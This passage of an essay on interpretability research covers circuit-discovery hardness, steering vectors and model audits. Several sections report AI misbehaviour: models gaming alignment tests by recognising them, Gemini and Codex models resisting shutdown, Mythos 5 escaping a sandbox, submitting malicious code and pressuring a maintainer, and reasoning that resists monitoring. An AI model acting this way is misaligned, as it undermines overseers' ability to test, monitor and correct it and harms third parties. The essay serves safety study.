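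The Alignment Research Center is still pursuing this agenda. Paul Christiano, who returned as its executive director in 2026, called it "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*. The Center has also launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. An estimator that worked on trained language models would be a breakthrough in the sense used here, because nobody can now predict how often a model will fail in ways that never appear in testing.

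### Whether anyone can find the explanation

Even with a good standard, finding an explanation that meets it could take too long. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies tasks such as finding a circuit, a small set of neurons that reproduces a network's output without the rest. A network with 1,000 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets, too many to try them all. The paper proves that the task is NP-hard even for a single input, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Requiring the circuit to work on every input makes the task harder still. Using a shallower network or accepting a circuit that is only close to the smallest doesn't help in general.

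One easier version of the task is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons left just before that change form a working circuit, and the last neuron removed is one that the circuit needs. For 1,000 neurons this takes at most 1,000 checks, but the circuit may still contain many neurons that it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues think that popular automated methods mostly find circuits like this, which would help explain why the circuits often fail outside the data used to find them.

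One reply is that these proofs concern the worst possible networks, and trained networks may be easier cases. NP-hard problems are often easier in practice than in the worst case. For example, programs routinely solve very large logic puzzles from industry, although they would fail on some much smaller ones. Nanda and colleagues did not have to search through the 2⁵¹² sets of neurons in their network, because most of the neurons fell into groups by frequency. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have helpful structure, but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods give inconsistent results.

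That evidence is weak, because those methods could do badly for other reasons, including the flawed criteria that Niels and Iván describe. The hardness results are also narrower than Wolfram's suspicion that no short explanation exists. They rule out a search method that is fast on every network, and people may not need the smallest circuit. But anyone who expects an automatic method to work on trained networks should be able to say which property of those networks makes the search easy, and so far nobody can do this for language models.

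The Alignment Research Center proposes instead to build the explanation while the network trains. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing practical beyond what running it would reveal. If weights could hide an algorithm in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. The Center therefore wants a second program to follow the training and record each piece of structure as it appears. It expects this to take about as much computation as the training, and considers doubling the computation a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. However, no one can write this program without first knowing what it should record.

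### Explanations for people

Drawing on the philosophy of science, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that generalises already contains an explanation of its behaviour in the steps that turn its input into output, and that the researcher's job is to extract it. They call a proposed explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the network's activity at each layer.

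This is stricter than requiring the right outputs. For example, someone could claim that the modular addition network adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more. That claim predicts every answer correctly but gets the network's intermediate values wrong. The rotation algorithm gets those values roughly right as well as the answers. Labels for single neurons also fall short of this standard.

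Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that are causal and falsifiable, concern the model itself, and refer to things that are really in it. They also connect understanding with compression, since a good explanation is shorter than the data it accounts for. But a zip file is also shorter than the document it encodes, and it doesn't help anyone understand that document. The compressed networks behind Wilson's guarantees have the same limitation.

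Their definition doesn't specify how close a match has to be, so it doesn't settle whether 95% is enough. It also relies on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this conjecture is true. The modular addition network supports it, but that network uses rotations and their identities, which mathematicians had already understood for centuries.

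The Alignment Research Center doesn't rely on this conjecture. It expects that an explanation of a large network may be as long as the network and as hard for a person to read, and it wants an algorithm, rather than a person, to use the explanation. The Center's approach could still succeed if people can't understand large networks. Developers might then know how often a model will fail without being able to understand why.

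## Working without a theory, and leaving the theory to AI

Developers release new models every few months and have to decide whether each one is safe enough, so they can't wait for the Alignment Research Center or anyone else to finish a theory. They test what a model does, read its written reasoning, and measure or alter its internal activity, usually without knowing why these methods work. Some researchers consider this the best use of the time available. Others hope AI will eventually work out the theory.

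### Google DeepMind's change of goal

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim at reverse-engineering whole networks, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained in December 2025 that the team had moved away from that goal over the previous year. The team considers the promise of its new approach the strongest reason, but it was also disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. Newer models had begun to behave in ways that were directly relevant to safety, such as recognising when they were being tested. Most existing techniques struggled with this behaviour because it came from large models that reason at length and use tools. Self-repair was another obstacle. When researchers switch off one component of a network, others often compensate, so an important component can look useless.

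The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how well they copied a model's activity with few features. After six months it had learned little about whether the features were useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, then tried a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than a linear probe, which gives each prompt a score

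score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

where the x's are numbers from the model's internal activity and researchers fit the w's and b to labelled examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise found that simple methods gave similar results on jobs such as spotting poor-quality datasets.

A method can copy data well and still fail to find the right parts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

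The team now starts from a long-term safety goal and picks a "proxy task", something measurable on today's models that should indicate progress towards the goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first. They can explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks. After that, they look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found. The task can be a test of understanding, such as predicting which change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people.

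The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic responded with a steering vector. To make one, a researcher records the model's activity on two contrasting prompts and takes the difference:

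v = activity when the situation looks like a test − activity when it looks real

new activity = activity − αv

The constant α sets how strongly to steer. When the vector was subtracted, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. A single pair of prompts was enough to make the best vector. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better.

However, anything else that differs between the two prompts also ends up in v. If the test prompt suggests ethics more strongly, subtracting v could make the model less ethical as well as less suspicious. Google DeepMind's team raises this possibility but doubts that it explains the result. The team also reports that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone, whereas with other vectors it did blackmail someone. Researchers therefore have to judge which vector shows how the model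 would really behave, without a theory on which to base that judgment.

The team also investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down while it was solving mathematics problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it could not finish the problems if it allowed the shutdown. When researchers told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. They did not need to study the model's internals. But another research group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The explanation for Gemini's behavior did not cover these models, and a theory might have shown in advance where that explanation would stop applying.

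### Studying networks from the top down

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, thinks trying to reverse-engineer neural networks was a mistake from the start. In the May 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, he compares these networks to other complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists forecast the weather by looking for higher-level patterns rather than following molecules, and most psychologists explain decisions in a similar way, without adding up the contributions of neurons.

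He also argues from compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to compress the model about a billionfold. If a description that short could capture what the model does, engineers probably wouldn't have needed such a large model. A summary is also likely to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

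This argument is strong against a short explanation of everything a model does, but weaker against short answers to particular questions. A full description of a living cell wouldn't fit in a paragraph, but one sentence can explain that cyanide kills cells by stopping them from using oxygen. An engineer who wants to know why a model disabled a script is asking a similarly specific question.

The commentary's review of past methods is more damaging, because several produced convincing explanations that turned out to be wrong. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier. In 2020 researchers replaced some of a classifier's layers with random values, and the maps barely changed, so they couldn't have depended much on what the network had learned. In 2021 researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, but on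 another dataset the neuron responded most to a different kind of sentence.

Hendrycks recommends representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and uses those patterns to control a model. His research group has used it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. Steering vectors do much the same thing, so Hendrycks and Nanda's team have ended up with similar tools. Hendrycks defends his preference by noting that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers. He infers that we learn less from individual components than from how they are organised. But redundancy could have the same effect, and redundant components can still be worth studying, just as an engineer can learn a lot from the engines of a twin-engine plane that can fly on one.

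A top-down approach could also lead to a theory. Carnot worked out the limit on the efficiency of heat engines using quantities that describe the whole engine, without knowing about molecules. Representation engineering has found useful directions but no comparable law connecting them. Hewitt found that one vector could push a model towards four different tasks depending on the vector's strength, which suggests that such a law would not be simple.

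### The defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied to the new pragmatism within a week of the Google DeepMind post, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares two ways of fixing a program. A programmer can print a few values, guess what went wrong and repeat. With a debugger, which shows the program's state directly, the programmer may discover several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects a full understanding of networks to help in the same way, especially when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model might be either honest or scheming.

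He also argues that understanding will stay useful for longer. Developers who know why a safety method works can tell which changes to a model might break it. Without that knowledge, they may not find out until the method fails. Gao expects the most dangerous systems to look very different from current models, so he considers this a serious weakness of the pragmatic approach.

The progress Gao cites comes from small language models that his team trained to have very few connections. In 2022, other researchers explained how an ordinary small model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuit they found contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. For behaviours of roughly similar complexity, the circuits in Gao's models use only about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is uneven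 because his team built new models to be readable. Gao guesses that the techniques could extend to existing models, but he grants that randomly chosen neurons in his own models are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits.

Gao agrees that researchers need feedback and thinks they already have it. A strict test would replace a model's activity with activity simulated from an explanation, then check whether the model works as well as before. On the strictest tests he can think of, every current method scores exactly zero. He takes this as a sign that the field has a clear way to measure improvement, although a test on which every method scores zero can't show which is closest. For now, researchers have to use weaker tests, such as the one on which Tigges and colleagues repaired 73% of the damage from switching off a neuron.

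One commenter under Gao's essay doubts that the goal makes sense, because a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and answering even one question with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. If Gao would settle for answers that are only more reliable than today's, the commenter sees no clear difference from pragmatic work. Another commenter gives a better reason to distinguish the two. A developer who trains a model until a detector of bad behaviour stops firing may teach the model to evade the detector. Someone who understands the cause of the behaviour can try to correct that cause instead, and may be harder to fool.

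Richard, a commenter on the Google DeepMind post, objects that the most important breakthroughs can't be planned. He thinks Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that asking them for results within ten years would have put them off. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The team admits that undirected research might produce the biggest insights and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. But it argues that too many researchers already prefer such work, so the next researcher should probably do something more practical.

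Nanda's own earlier work is a good test of the rule. His study of the network that adds by rotation explained a tiny model doing an artificial task. The team no longer thinks researchers should explore freely in such settings, so the study would now need a convincing link to safety and a task to measure success. That network is still the standard example of a complete explanation, and researchers in learning mechanics have used it to study why training produces such a mechanism. A field that followed the rule strictly might not have this example. But nobody has since explained a large language model as completely, so the team had reason to doubt that more work of this kind would produce such an explanation in time.

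### Amodei's deadline

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was much more optimistic in April 2025. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years, researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal a wide range of faults in even very advanced models. He wanted it sooner because he thought AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

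Amodei counted sparse autoencoders among recent breakthroughs a month after Google DeepMind announced that it was giving them lower priority. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he estimated that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, so the features would represent at most about 3% of the medium-sized model's concepts. He also described an experiment in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. Google DeepMind's team thinks the experiment was useful but notes that the investigators had a dataset containing the suspicious training documents, so a good search engine could do part of the investigation.

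Anthropic has since moved closer to Google DeepMind's position. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team had historically focused mainly on trying to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but had shifted over the past year towards work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now looks for signs of misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, investigates the causes of unwanted behaviour, and does some basic science.

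These are real uses, and interpretability matters more to Anthropic's safety work than it did when Amodei wrote. But working out why a model misbehaved is easier than finding the problem beforehand. Nobody knows how many problems a model has, so it is also hard to define detecting "most" of them. Researchers can calculate a success rate for planted flaws, but these may be easier to find than natural ones. Unless Anthropic settles for that measure, the 2027 goal looks out of reach, though the deadline for the bet on an MRI is 2030 at the earliest.

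### What an audit can establish

Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 shows what present methods can do. It combined tests of behaviour with a study of the model's internal activity. The model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's report on the release. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low.

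For the internal part, an investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of the tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for various hidden states. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked the state to a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

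This is an achievement for interpretability, since a model's words alone might not have revealed it. But cheema points out that the audit gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Nobody can correct the 3.1% without knowing which effect is larger.

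In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. This did not reduce the attacks, so the model probably wasn't attacking because it believed nothing was real. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear whether they are safer or only better at spotting tests.

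AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering the possibility doesn't mean acting on it, so this figure is compatible with the 43% from Anthropic's audit. In the worst case, though, a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and only the tests it doesn't suspect are informative. Passing 3,000 tests would normally show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If only 4% of them were informative, 120 would remain, and the upper limit would rise to 2.5%. Getting back to 0.1% would take 75,000 tests, and even the unsuspected ones might not resemble ordinary use.

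Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, argues that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Its evidence comes from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the new models, and alignment tests. Anthropic says each of these makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If each would reduce the odds fivefold on its own, and the four are independent, together they reduce the odds 625-fold. The combined reduction might be far smaller if a misaligned model that recognises tests could produce much of the same evidence.

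The report lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Outside checks were also limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, had to be based on the report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but removed nothing.

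Reading a model's written reasoning, which solved the Gemini case, is also becoming less dependable. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Developers would naturally respond by relying more on internal activity. Probes and steering vectors can help with that today, but developers who depend on them need to know when they will stop working. Gao hopes to learn this from a fuller understanding.

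### Whether AI will supply the theory

People who expect AI to produce the missing theory can point to its record in mathematics. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published an internal Anthropic model's proof that two long-standing hypotheses in computer science are false. In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also reports results on two open problems in the physics of black holes.

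Proving a conjecture is an unusually good task for an AI because the goal is exact and a computer can check a fully formal proof. Some questions about neural networks are nearly as precise. The Alignment Research Center has a conjecture about estimating a network's average output, and researchers in singular learning theory lack exact learning coefficients for most networks. AI might make quick progress on these problems. It could also test theories by training thousands of small networks and comparing the results with a formula's predictions. A scoring rule could reward the formula that best predicts, before training, a network's compressed size or the spread of scores among copies of BERT.

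Other questions are not ready to be left to AI, because researchers have no agreed definition of a feature, a circuit or a good explanation. An AI can't prove a theorem about features until someone decides what they are. Finding the right definition may be most of the breakthrough, as it was when Shannon defined perfect secrecy. An AI could propose thousands of definitions, but someone would have to recognise the good one.

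Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) suggests that current models are weak at this. Epoch gave six recent models research tasks drawn from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so having them judge one another's theories might not help.

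Those are serious faults in anyone looking for a concept that doesn't follow from existing ideas. But the tasks came from a single organisation and were not attempts at mathematical theory, where models have done much better. Models are also improving fast, so the result is better evidence about who can lead such research now than about what AI will be able to do in a few years.

AI already does much of the routine work of interpretability, such as labelling the neurons in Goodfire's study. It can also improve safety without explaining anything. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception and privacy violations. It searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, and trained models to test them. For all ten, it found changes that improved the models' scores on public benchmarks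 without making them less capable. This is Google DeepMind's approach, but faster, and it has the same weakness, because a model can score better on a benchmark without improving at what the benchmark is meant to measure.

Safety adds a difficulty that mathematics doesn't have, because a misaligned AI asked whether a similar AI is honest might have a reason to give a false explanation. Developers could test the explanation's predictions, as they would with any theory, but they can't safely or realistically test the cases that worry them most. A formal proof would avoid this problem, since a sound checker rejects false proofs even if their author is dishonest. But it would still have to prove the right statement, and no one can yet write "this model is honest" in a form that a computer can check.

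### Whether people could follow it

Mario Krenn, a physicist who uses AI to design experiments, worries about a science that predicts without understanding. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), he and his colleagues imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment. It would transform technology, but scientists would not be satisfied until they knew how it made its predictions. Krenn and his colleagues propose that an AI understands a theory if it can teach the theory to a person, who can then explain it as well as the AI can.

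Simon and colleagues want their theory to be intuitive as well as predictive. By that standard, a formula that only an AI could use would be an incomplete theory, however accurate it was. Mathematicians have faced a similar problem since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. Their proof needed a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians accept the result, but many still regret that the proof gives little sense of why it is true.

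Been Kim, who argued with Hewitt and Geirhos that people need new words for the concepts machines form, has tested whether experts can learn such concepts. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Kim and other colleagues studied AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself. They looked for a direction v in its internal activity that satisfied

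v · (activity on the line of play it chose) ≥ v · (activity on a worse line)

across many positions, and preferred directions that used few neurons. They kept those that seemed to be missing from human games. They also required each concept to be teachable to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, using positions that illustrated it.

Four top grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions. All four did better on a new set of puzzles afterward. This suggests that people can learn concepts from a machine that it was never taught by a person, even when those concepts have no name. But four players are too few to show how large the effect is, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. The researchers had also discarded the concepts that were hard to teach, so the experiment can't show what share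 of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Krenn's test requires explaining the idea behind a move, which is harder than finding the move.

The computer-science proof from October is more encouraging on this point, because Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened what the model had produced. But they were experts working with definitions their field already shared. A theory of neural networks built on new concepts would be harder to understand, because readers would first have to learn those concepts, as the grandmasters did.

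How much it matters that people can't follow a theory depends on what they want it for. An engineer can use a formula for the learning rate without following its derivation, because they can soon see from the loss whether it works. Someone deciding whether to release a powerful model needs a reason to believe a claim about situations nobody has tested. If no person can follow the theory behind that claim, they have to trust the AI that produced it, and most of their evidence about that AI will come from tests it may have recognised as tests.
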